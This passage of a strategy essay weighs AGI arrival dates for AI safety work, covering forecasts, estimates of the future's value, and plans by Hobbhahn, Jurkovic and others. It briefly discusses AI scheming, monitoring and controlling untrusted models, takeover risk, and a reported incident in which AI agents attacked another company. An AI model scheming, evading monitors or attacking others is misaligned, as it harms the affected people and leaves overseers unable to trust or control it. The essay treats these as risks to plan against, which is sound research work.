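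The growth model also needs a new input. In 2015 the median researcher thought the late problem had received more work than the early one, but that may no longer be true. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy make up 67% of recorded events up to 2013 and 6% since 2024, while technical safety has risen to about 60%, much of it concerned with present-day models. These are shares of the events the compiler collected, so they show the direction of change better than its size. If the two problems have now received equal amounts of work, the student's figure in the growth model falls to 0.23, and recruiting people for late arrival would be more than four times as valuable as recruiting them for early arrival.

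The first model's results all assume logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change them substantially. Returns hardly diminish at all in some tasks. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. If safety work were like that, the number of other people working on it would not affect the value of an extra hour, and for the student with a ten-year cut-off, an hour of work for early arrival would be worth about 0.35 times as much as an hour for late arrival. If the value of an extra hour were inversely proportional to the square root of the total work, the two would be nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.1.

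The Global Priorities Project notes that a problem may also include a large amount of predictable, unavoidable work. If making AI safe took at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing and early arrival left time for only 500, an extra hour for early arrival would achieve nothing. An extra hour for late arrival would also achieve nothing if people already knew a slow but reliable method and had ample time to finish it. The logarithmic model therefore suits someone who is very unsure how hard AI safety is, but not someone who is confident that it is nearly hopeless in the short run or fairly easy given time.

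*Timelines to what?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single career choice, a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027. The degree makes its holder 40% more effective each year afterwards, until the end of 2036. The essay uses rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032 and 20% from 2033 to 2036. Someone who goes straight into a job is working during all three periods, which total 60 percentage points. Someone who takes the degree misses the first 15 points but counts the other 45 at 1.4 times their value, which makes 63, so taking the degree is slightly better.

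The essay then triples the weight on the years before 2029, because fewer people will be working on the problem if AI comes that soon and because it is easier to see what needs doing. These reasons are much the same as Cotton-Barratt's resource and relevance ratios. The job now scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. The multiplier comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay concedes that the figure may be completely wrong. However, any multiplier above 1.2 would change the decision by making the job score higher than the degree.

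## The dispute over which arrival dates reward effort most

In the master's degree example, any multiplier above 1.2 on the years before 2029 was enough to reverse the decision, so it matters whether those years should get one. People often say they should, because few people are working on the problem now and an AI takeover is more likely if AI comes soon. In January 2026 Forethought published a rough research note in which Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill accept both reasons but doubt that they settle the question. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, and how good it is may also depend on when AI arrives.

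Taylor and MacAskill compare three scenarios, in which full automation of AI R&D comes by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably achieves this first. Governments have made little use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. By 2035, there is a substantial possibility that China leads. By 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead, and AI has been part of the economy for years. They also expect takeoff, the progress from automated research to AI far beyond human ability, to be slower at later dates.

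### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Someone can make the long-term future better by lowering the chance of a takeover or by improving what happens if no takeover occurs. The benefit of lowering the chance is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future people would have without a takeover. The benefit of improving the future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover, because the improvement would be lost if a takeover occurred.

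A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the total gain from an action as

(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>) × *K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub> × (*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

Here *P* is the chance of avoiding a takeover and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript *b* means without the action, and *x* means with it. Suppose people have a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover and the future would then be worth 0.21. Raising the chance to 61% adds 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021. Raising the value to 0.22 instead adds 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006.

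### The estimate, factor by factor

In the appendix, Taylor and MacAskill each estimate *K* for the three dates. They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in reaching a near-best future, and that any of four failures would make such a future very unlikely. *K* is then the chance of avoiding all four. They set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once people have avoided the failures, to 1 for every date because neither has a strong view of how it varies. Each row below assumes success in the rows above it.

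| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
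| Published total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the entries | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor thinks this could happen if one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, she gives the US an 85% chance of gaining that lead and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining it and about a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.24, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. For arrival in 2045, she lowers the US coup risk to 7%, partly because a slower takeoff gives some protection, but raises China's chance of dominance to 50%. MacAskill's estimates follow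 a similar pattern.

The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. They are a little more likely if transformative AI arrives later, because dangerous capabilities then exist for longer before anyone has a lasting defence.

The third row covers whether enough of the people in power have values that would lead them, given good reflection, to something near the best future. MacAskill's totals are only about a quarter of Taylor's because of this row, where he gives some weight to the view that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would have such values. Under this row, both authors also worry about power falling to a group just too large to count in the first row, such as 100 people.

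The fourth row covers the risks that people fix their values too early, adopt persuasive ideas that corrupt those values, or fail to reach compromises between different moral views. Taylor thinks an open society is most likely in the 2035 scenario, and she worries more about harmful ideas spreading in the 2045 one. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about this row. He mentions that people might need strict state control of information to survive a flood of AI-made persuasion, which would count in China's favour.

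Taylor's published total for 2045 seems to be wrong. Her four entries multiply to about 0.157, which makes the future worth 75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, not the published 93%. MacAskill's entries give 62% instead of the published 58%. After these corrections, both Taylor's and MacAskill's totals are still highest for 2035, though MacAskill's totals for 2027 and 2045 are nearly equal.

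### How much more risk must early work remove?

The published totals imply that the future after an avoided takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one according to Taylor (0.27 / 0.21), and 54% more according to MacAskill (0.068 / 0.044). If the two dates are equally likely, a person should plan for 2027 only if they could cut the risk of takeover by at least 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in that scenario for each point they could cut in the 2035 one.

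The rule leaves out how likely each scenario is, and including this changes the rule a great deal for the adviser and the student. Suppose that arrival by the end of 2030 counts as the 2027 scenario, arrival from 2031 to 2038 counts as the 2035 one, and transformative AI arrives together with automated research. On the lognormal forecasts used earlier, the 2055 forecaster sees a 5% chance of arrival in the first period and an 18% chance in the second. He should prefer work for the first period only if it cuts risk by 4.7 to 5.7 times as much as work for the second. The 2028 forecaster puts the chances at 72% and 21%, so she should prefer work for the first period even if it cuts risk by only about half as much.

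Nearly all of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the last two rows. If the 2027 entries in those rows matched the 2035 ones, the advantage would shrink to 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses". Their agreement that the advantage is at least 29% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially since they wrote the note together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments.

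Taylor and MacAskill initially expected the future to be better if AI came later, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic, but the exercise made them much less sure. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They think the main lesson is to include the value of the future in the comparison at all.

### Direct work, funding and better futures

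Taylor and MacAskill think work against takeover has the highest leverage if AI arrives two to ten years after their note, so roughly from 2028 to 2036. For direct work, they favour dates near the start of that range. Experienced researchers and policy staff can begin immediately, and Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that these people can reduce risk by enough extra in the early scenario to satisfy the rule. However, they estimate only the value of the future, not how much anyone could reduce risk at each date, so their recommendation for direct work rests on a judgement about risk reduction.

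Money is harder to use quickly. The AI safety community may be rich in the 2027 scenario because of investments in AI companies, but it would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before research is automated, because new organisations need time to grow and new researchers need training. A slower takeoff might also leave a period in which funders could pay for large amounts of AI labour that people can still control, so the authors suggest that funders aim closer to 2035.

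They tentatively advise people who want to improve the future to focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives in 2045, mainly because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, so an improvement is more likely to survive. They are unsure whether people could achieve a bigger improvement by then. Another two decades should bring better ideas, but the safety community now has close links to the leading companies and could lose that influence if a government project or developers in China took the lead. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much at the later date, but losing a third of one's influence would cancel that advantage.

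MacAskill's low totals also affect the choice between the two kinds of work. With *K* at 0.044 instead of 0.21, cutting takeover risk by one point adds only 0.00044, while raising *K* by 0.01 still adds 0.006 if people have a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover. The less someone expects from a future without a takeover, the stronger the case for trying to improve it. According to the paper, this favours late dates.

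### Greenblatt's case for early dates

When Ord's *Broad Timelines* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of it but still thought that most people, or at least most of the field's labour weighted by quality, should focus on early arrival. He put the chance of full automation of AI R&D at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Besides the smaller number of people working on the problem, he gave three reasons why work aimed at early dates has more leverage.

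He finds it easier to aim work at a world that has changed little, because nearsightedness is a smaller problem there. Someone preparing for 2045 may not even know which country will lead. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord largely agrees, accepting that work for early dates is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared.

Greenblatt also expects early arrival to be riskier, and he thinks most interventions achieve more where the risk is higher. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) illustrates why with an example. Halving a 50% risk of extinction lowers it by 25 percentage points, while halving a 1% risk lowers it by half a point, so if both took equal effort, that effort would achieve 50 times as much in the riskier case. But they may not take equal effort, and a 99% risk might be much harder to halve than a 50%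 one. Greenblatt says his argument depends on his views about how high the risk is and which interventions work best.

His last reason is that he expects people to avoid some biases when they plan for a near and specific situation. This seems the weakest of the three as an argument about dates, because people planning for 2035 can also write down a detailed scenario, though they are more likely to get the details wrong.

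He has most sympathy for an objection close to Taylor and MacAskill's conclusion. It holds that a large share of work should go into improving the future, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim but is very uncertain. Separately from the question of leverage, he expects work done for early dates to stay useful if AI comes late.

### Delaney's opposing lists

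Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives reasons on both sides and concludes that the case for early dates is somewhat stronger. He shares Greenblatt's points about neglect and predictability, and adds that people who prepare for early arrival can change course if the next few years show that AI is further off than expected, while people who prepare for late arrival can't recover lost years if AI arrives suddenly. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

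But effort could achieve more if AI arrives later, because many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten or twenty years. Some work, perhaps including certain international agreements, also has to be done in sequence and so needs more time. Delaney also thinks that anyone who expects the Trump administration to ignore calls for AI regulation has a reason to plan for its successors. Ord argues that politics could also become easier if AI takes longer, because national or international projects are more likely to displace companies at the frontier and mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters.

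Kokotajlo asked about the same trade-off in November 2020, when his own forecasts were getting earlier. One suggestion in the discussion that followed, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, was that AI safety might become neglected again if AI takes a very long time, because progress could stall and the people who had warned about AI could be discredited. A late arrival would then be less likely to mean a crowded field. Another suggestion was that some other catastrophe might happen first, which would discount the value of work for later dates. A 1% annual chance of such a catastrophe would remove about a quarter of the expected value of work for 2055 but only 2% of the value of work for 2028. Taylor and MacAskill allow for a much smaller effect, a difference of two or three percentage points between their 2027 and 2045 scenarios.

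### How the expected risk changes the best date

Two of Delaney's considerations depend on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely overall may believe that things go wrong mainly when AI arrives unusually soon and catches everyone unprepared, and so should prepare for an early arrival, a strategy Delaney calls firefighting. Someone who thinks catastrophe almost certain may believe that humanity survives only if it gets much more time, and so should prepare for a late arrival, when effort might still succeed. Card players call this playing to your outs, which means playing as though you will draw the cards that could still save a losing game.

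Delaney refers to a logistic curve, which makes the reasoning clearer. On this S-shaped curve, the chance of success rises slowly near 0%, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. If *p* is the chance of success, a small push raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). The same push therefore raises the chance about eight times as much at 80% (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) as at 98% (0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196), and about eight times as much at 20% as at 2%.

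The table applies this to three invented sets of risks. It counts arrival by the end of 2036 as early and assumes that an hour of work gives the same push along the curve at either date. The last two columns multiply leverage by the probabilities from the two lognormal forecasts.

| Risk of catastrophe if AI arrives early | Risk if it arrives late | Gain from a push if early, divided by gain if late | Share of expected gain from early arrival, 2028 forecaster | Share of expected gain from early arrival, 2055 forecaster |
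|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 8.2 | 99% | 65% |
| 60% | 40% | 1 | 91% | 19% |
| 98% | 80% | 0.12 | 55% | 3% |

In the optimistic first row, the student should care more about AI arriving by the end of 2036 than about later arrival, although he gives early arrival only a 19% chance. He puts the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, and 70% of that risk comes from early arrival. If a catastrophe happens, there is an even chance that it comes with AI that arrives before late 2034, about 21 years before his median date. In the pessimistic last row, the adviser should give nearly half of her attention to arrival after 2036, although she gives it only a 9% chance. The adviser and the student could therefore have median dates 27 years apart and still reach fairly similar plans, if she were very pessimistic about the risk and he were not.

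The middle row also limits Greenblatt's second reason. Early arrival is riskier there, at 60% against 40%, but a push gains the same amount in both cases. Extra risk increases leverage only up to about 50%, after which more of it makes an hour of work less valuable. (This ignores how crowded the field is, which usually favours early dates.)

A pessimist can take the argument for late dates too far. Suppose she plans only for a world where AI arrives late, governments cooperate and alignment turns out to be easy. If these are independent and each has a 30% chance, that world has less than a 3% chance of occurring. She should give it extra weight for the good she could do in it, but also account for how unlikely it is.

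Delaney tentatively suggests that people plan for the 30th percentile of their timeline, the date by which they think AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That is January 2028 for the adviser and mid-2042 for the student, so the rule would shrink the gap between them from 27 years to about 14. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their effect across all dates. The rule also can't suit everyone, because the dates that matter most depend on the risks. With the risks in the first row of the table, half of the student's expected gain comes from AI that arrives before early 2035, the 14th percentile of his forecast. With those in the last row, the halfway point is 2064, about the 58th percentile.

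### Takeoff speed, China and what counts as a good future

Most of Taylor and MacAskill's argument depends on beliefs about risk, takeoff or China, but predictability, flexibility and the value of experience matter regardless. Even their advice to aim at 2045 when trying to improve the future depends on the risk of takeover. For an optimist who thinks humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding takeover if transformative AI arrives in 2027 and a 99% chance if it arrives in 2045, the later date makes such work only 4% more valuable. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 5% and 30%, it makes the work six times as valuable.

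They believe a later takeoff will be slower, which affects their estimates of both the risk of takeover and the value of the future. They reason that AI can improve through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories, and that the fastest of these processes will probably be automated first. If AI research is harder than people think, that would also make AI arrive later and improve more slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, because the world currently has relatively little spare computing power that a new AI system could suddenly exploit. The spare supply could grow later through new chip technology, a surge of investment, or a ban on large training runs that lets chips accumulate. One objection is that companies still have plenty of room to increase their use of computing power over the next few years, so the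 spare supply may not be small now.

If late takeoffs are faster than early ones, the coup risks in Taylor's estimate might run in the opposite order. Swapping her American figures, to give a risk of 7% in 2027 and 22% in 2045, reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2027 from 29% to 11%. The order of the takeover risks could reverse too. That would remove the main argument for aiming at 2045 when trying to improve the future, which is that humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover then.

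China affects the comparison between 2035 and 2045 most. If a Chinese lead carried no more risk of extreme concentration than an American one, Taylor's totals would be about 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. The 2045 total stays low because of the last two rows, where she and MacAskill also count China's influence to some extent. If China were the only reason her figures in those rows fall after 2035, removing the fall would raise the 2045 total to 0.32, about equal to the total for 2035. Taylor also gives other reasons for the decline, so this is the largest change that a different view of China could make.

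The ranking also assumes that only a near-best future has much value. Many people would be nearly as satisfied with a future that simply avoids takeover, dictatorship and catastrophe. For them, only the first two rows of the appendix matter, and the three dates are almost equal in value, with 2035 worth 4 to 6% more than 2027 and 8 to 10% more than 2045. Someone with that view who works against takeover can nearly ignore Taylor and MacAskill's correction and consider only how likely each date is and how much risk they could remove if AI arrived then.

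## Which safety projects gain or lose with the date

Once someone has decided how much weight to give early and late arrival, the first thing to consider about a project is how long it will take to produce useful results, because that determines its chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. But projects that produce results quickly tend to rely on today's models and companies, so they may be of little use if AI arrives after those have gone. Early arrival is the greater risk for serial work, whose steps must be done in order, because extra staff can't make up for a late start.

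The table sorts ten kinds of project in this way, and its payoff times are rough guesses. Model weights are the numbers that training a model produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, while interpretability researchers study how it works inside. Theoretical work on agency is about what it means for any system, human or artificial, to have goals and act on them. Middle powers are countries such as Britain, France and Japan, which have influence but can't match the US or China. Human intelligence enhancement means making people cleverer, for example by selecting embryos, in the hope that they can solve problems that today's researchers can't.

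| Project | Payoff time | Depends on today's AI | Serial work | Gains if AI comes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans built on existing techniques | Under 1 year | Strongly | Little | Early | A company could use the plan at once, but new techniques would soon make it out of date. |
| Securing model weights | 2–5 years | Partly | Much | Early, if work starts now | Thieves will want the weights at any date, but the strongest defences take years to build. |
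| Evaluations | Under 1 year | Strongly | Little | Early | A test can inform a decision within months, but later models outgrow it. |
| Interpretability | 1–10 years | Partly | Some | Early for tools, late for basic understanding | Researchers can apply their present tools now, but a full account of how models work may need many rounds of research. |
| Theoretical work on agency | 10 years or more | Hardly | Much | Late | Each result builds on earlier ones, and a sound theory should also cover new kinds of AI. |
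| US policy | Months to 10 years | Partly | Some | Early for emergency measures, late for major laws | An executive order can take months, while a major law usually needs years of campaigning. |
| Policy in China and middle powers | 5–15 years | Hardly | Some | Late | Trust takes years to build, and more countries may be developing advanced AI by then. |
| Student outreach | 5–15 years | Hardly | Much | Late | Students have to finish their studies and gain experience before they can contribute much. |
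| Founding a field | About 10 years | Hardly | Much | Late | The founders have to train people who can then train others. |
| Human intelligence enhancement | 20 years or more | Not at all | Much | Late | The children would have to grow up before they could do research. |

The two forecasters disagree most about the bottom row. If enhancement takes 25 years to produce working researchers, the 2055 forecaster sees a 55% chance that they will be ready in time, and the 2028 forecaster sees about a 2% chance.

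### Hobbhahn's plan for AI by 2027

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) sets out a plan built on existing techniques. Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, imagines an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and is willing to carry out his plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. He assumes that before then alignment research will produce no major breakthroughs, companies will keep using roughly the same kind of model, and the US and UK will pass no sweeping laws.

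He sets two minimum aims. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company must be able to protect its model weights and technical secrets against most attacks by hostile states. The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, must also not be scheming successfully, meaning secretly working against its developers without being stopped. If the company achieves both, he hopes this AI could do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, and that the company could use the results to make the next system safe.

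His top priorities are security, evaluations, research into why models scheme, and ways to monitor and restrict systems that can't yet be trusted. He suggests searching 100 million real responses from a model for signs of scheming, which would take little effort for anyone who has the data. He ranks basic interpretability research lower because working out the fundamentals first is too risky with two or three years to go. He still wants researchers to apply their existing tools to a company's best model, for example to build a detector for bad behaviour. An interpretability researcher who comes to accept a 2027 date could therefore stay in her field and switch projects.

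Hobbhahn doubts that a company could put all the strongest security protections in place within two or three years, so it will have to choose among them. Some will matter only once AI does the company's research, but they take years to develop, so work on them has to start before they feel necessary. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2055 can support this work too, but might prefer to train security specialists, whose skills will still be useful after any particular data centre is gone.

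Hobbhahn first wrote that a plan without his top priorities would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader objected that some of them would probably be enough without the others, and Hobbhahn accepted the weaker claim that leaving any of them out means taking more risk than humanity should. So someone who has only a year, and may have to do only part of the plan, can still expect that part to help.

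Another reader pointed out that the plan leaves nearly everything to AI companies, because Hobbhahn assumes that governments won't react in time. People who relied on governments would instead show officials what dangerous AI can do, and choose and train the experts who will brief them. They would also draft proposals for an international project or for checking that countries keep an agreement, so that these are ready if the political mood suddenly changes. The reader's example was the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The objection is strong, because in Hobbhahn's own hopeful scenario the US government and military protect the leading AI project, and little in his plan would bring that about.

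### Jurkovic's plan for a three-year timeline

Nikola Jurkovic gave governments a larger role in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, written at the end of 2024. His median forecast for AGI, which he defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. He expected people to do most of the research at AI companies until the end of 2026, and AI agents to do most of it after that. He thought the main task before this handover was to find safe ways to delegate research to AI. Afterwards, much would depend on the quality of the agents' research plan and on the company's priorities. For example, giving safety 25% of the computing power instead of 0.1% might make a large difference.

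He also listed conditions for humanity's survival that nobody had yet met. Companies had no public plan for handing research over to AI, and they couldn't keep out hostile states. If the government took control of them, it would need a plan experts had prepared in advance and would have to avoid driving out the people who understood AI safety. Jurkovic put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at around 15%, mostly because of the tensions he expected AGI to cause.

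Jurkovic advised researchers outside the companies to multiply the importance of their research by the chance that a company will use it. As a rough test, they could ask whether the company's staff would share the result on their internal chat. A long project is less likely to be used if AI comes early. AI may arrive before the project finishes, and Jurkovic also expected government secrecy to cut outsiders off once AI was doing most of the research.

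### Which of their forecasts came true

In February 2026, Jurkovic added a note to the LessWrong copy of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, calling his numerical predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish" and saying that AI had affected the world less than he expected. He had predicted, among other things, that by the end of 2025 AI assistants would competently do most software tasks that take a person two hours.

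His main coding forecast for 2026 was that AI agents would competently do tasks lasting several days. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports this for very large software engineering tasks, but only when people can check the results easily and cheaply.

Hobbhahn expected the length of engineering task that AI could do reliably to grow from about half an hour in 2024 to between two and four hours in 2025, a four- to eightfold increase, and then to eight hours in 2026. According to Redwood Research, the length of task that AI could complete half the time doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, a roughly elevenfold increase over the year. So growth was at least as fast as Hobbhahn expected, although Redwood's figure is for a 50% success rate, which isn't reliable.

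He also thought that in 2026 AI would sometimes produce research good enough for a leading conference. It is harder to say whether AI can do this, partly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people still control the research and that much of the speed-up comes from using AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, but overall progress at the company had only about doubled in speed.

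Jurkovic's forecast that the US government would put the AI companies under oversight close to nationalisation in late 2026 has failed so far. In early November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that President Trump's administration had encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety. Hobbhahn's assumption that governments would do little has been more accurate. People who spent 2025 drafting plans for a government takeover have not yet been able to use them, though the plans may stay useful for a few years.

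On 17 November, mainly because of METR's report, Jurkovic moved his median back to around the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. In a later post, he argues that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months. He therefore thinks most people without technical skills should press the companies to slow down, or lobby California for a law or an executive order. He would lobby the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. For technical people outside the companies, he favours measuring how far AI has automated AI research and investigating cases where systems misbehave.

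This advice favors different policy work depending on the date. A governor could sign an order within a year, but a movement that aims to change public opinion and then Congress would probably need much longer. The advice also depends on a median that has moved a long way in both directions. In February 2026, Jurkovic put his median at the end of 2029, nearly four years away. By November it was little more than one year away. Someone who had started a three-year project in February because of his forecast would now have to work out what she could salvage from it.

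### Governance strategies before and after 2030

Around the end of 2022, Siméon Campos compared AI governance strategies for AGI arriving in 5 to 10 years and in 15 to 20, with 2030 as the dividing line. If AGI came before 2030, he expected one of fewer than 15 companies already working on it to build it first, because a newcomer couldn't develop the expertise in time. He therefore favoured working with those companies on how they govern themselves, and persuading their researchers to take the risks seriously. He doubted that national policy would help much by then, since politicians follow only after campaigners have won over voters.

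Campos thought that after 2030 there might be more than 50 companies in the race, along with some governments. Persuading companies one at a time would then work less well, and working with governments would be more useful. China would also be more likely to lead. He recommended building ties with Chinese researchers early and avoiding talk of "the US against China", which could make AI safety look like something Americans were trying to impose.

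He gave each strategy a percentage for how sure he was that it suited one period better than the other. He was 90% sure that general community building suited a late date and 75% sure that work on company governance suited an early one, but only 65% sure that working with national governments suited a late date. As one reader complained, the percentages don't show how much better a strategy becomes. A planner would need to know that, because a strategy could be certain to gain from a later date but gain very little.

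Recruiting also changes with the date. For an early date, Campos would look for senior researchers and for young people with unusually strong motivation. He thought that winning over a senior researcher was probably at least ten times as valuable over the next five years as winning over a junior one. Funders should also be less choosy then. If the people who want to found an important new organisation are good but not ideal, Campos would wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI were coming after 2030, but would probably fund these ones if it were coming sooner.

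One reader doubted Campos's view that governments would matter little before 2030. Private firms and criminals do much of the work on cyber weapons, but states fund and direct a good deal of it, and AI might develop in the same way. So far the US government's hands-off approach fits Campos's view better, although a single law in California could change that. Campos was also 60% sure that people who expected AGI early should avoid publicising its risks, in case they drew governments into the race. He meant this only while governments knew little about AGI, so the advice has expired.

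### The case for work that pays off late

Ord thinks people who work on AI safety probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. His examples in his Forethought essay include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing foundational research, making a major career change, rising through a government department and training promising students. He accepts that shorter projects would beat most of these over the next three years.

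Two of Ord's examples come from his own experience. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. He estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments want to hire them. These cases show how much a long project can achieve, but Ord chose them because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how often such projects fail. Even a success like Dafoe's would have a 90% chance of coming too late for the 2028 forecaster.

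Ord also argues that AI would arrive in a very different world in 2035 than in 2028. In 2028, the US would probably still have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies would be much the same as today. By 2035, another full presidential term would have passed. A financial crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies, and China might have built its own advanced chip industry in response to American export controls, or invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips. The core methods could also have changed, since nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a large language model or the transformer, the design that today's systems use.

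He concludes that people should be less keen on work that depends on details of today's world and more open to ideas that would fail today. He also thinks they should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and should spend less time on the daily AI news.

This argument also counts against some long projects. Nobody can write a useful safety plan for a company that doesn't exist yet, and an eight-year project can easily finish in a world its founders didn't foresee. If transformative AI arrives late, the argument favours training people, building trusted institutions and developing theories that apply to many kinds of AI. Theoretical work on agency is one example, although part of its value depends on whether AI could later finish it faster.

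Taylor and MacAskill give more practical examples in their Forethought note. If AI comes in 2035 or 2045, it makes more sense to support candidates for state or junior national office, because the winners have time to reach higher positions. Investing in today's leading AI companies makes more sense if AI comes early, since an AI slump or new competitors could wipe out the gains later. Work for early dates can also train researchers who turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But they warn that some work for late dates loses value if people put it off. Outreach to students is an example, because someone who hears about AI safety at 18 may be an experienced researcher by 30, and nobody can speed that up much in 2040.

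### Projects that don't depend on one date

Campos thought that funders should prepare for a range of dates, but that individuals can't. He advised individuals to pick a year and aim to have solved their part of the problem by then. A person can do better than this if her project has good transfer, meaning it keeps a large share of its value if AI arrives on a different date from the one she planned for.

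*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends choosing work that helps on any timeline. Its example is campaigning for a pause in AI development, because the demand doesn't depend on what the latest model can do. But the methods still depend on the date. Jurkovic also wants a pause or something close to it, but his deadline of 6 to 12 months rules out most movement building.

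Another way is to keep a usable version of the project ready at every stage. Computer scientists call a program an anytime algorithm if someone can stop it at any moment and still get an answer, which improves the longer it runs. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the *Most Important Century* essays on AI, suggested a similar approach called "anytime alignment". A researcher writes down exactly what she would do if it suddenly became clear that a company could build transformative AI within a few months using today's techniques. She might specify which safety task to train an AI for, which small experiments to run first and how to limit what the AI can do during training. She then estimates the chance that the plan ends in catastrophe, asks critics where they disagree, and improves the plan. Hobbhahn's plan is close to this, and he also asked readers to send him better ones.

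The same approach works for several projects in the table. A theorist of agency could publish her definitions and a list of open problems before she has any theorems, so that others can start working on the problems. Someone working on US policy could draft an emergency order first and turn it into a full bill later. People who want to found a field could begin with a workshop for researchers who can contribute at once. Human intelligence enhancement is much harder to divide into useful stages, because the enhanced children couldn't do much research until they grew up.

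Each stage of a project has to be useful to somebody even if the next one never comes. A tool that a company can run meets this requirement, but a progress report usually doesn't. The early version should also be a step towards the later one. Otherwise it is a separate project that delays the main one.

### A five-year project in three parts

Suppose a researcher plans a five-year interpretability project worth 100 points if it finishes before transformative AI arrives. She could publish everything at the end, or she could release a tool for checking current models after one year, a method tested on several kinds of model after three, and a general account of why it works after five. If the parts are worth 25, 25 and 50 points, the forecasts used earlier for payoff times give these expected values.

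| Part | Ready after | Value if in time | Expected value, 2028 forecaster | Expected value, 2055 forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for current models | 1 year | 25 | 18.0 | 24.9 |
| Method tested on several kinds of model | 3 years | 25 | 9.2 | 24.3 |
| General account | 5 years | 50 | 11.1 | 46.4 |
| All three parts | | 100 | 38.3 | 95.6 |
| Everything published at the end | 5 years | 100 | 22.3 | 92.9 |

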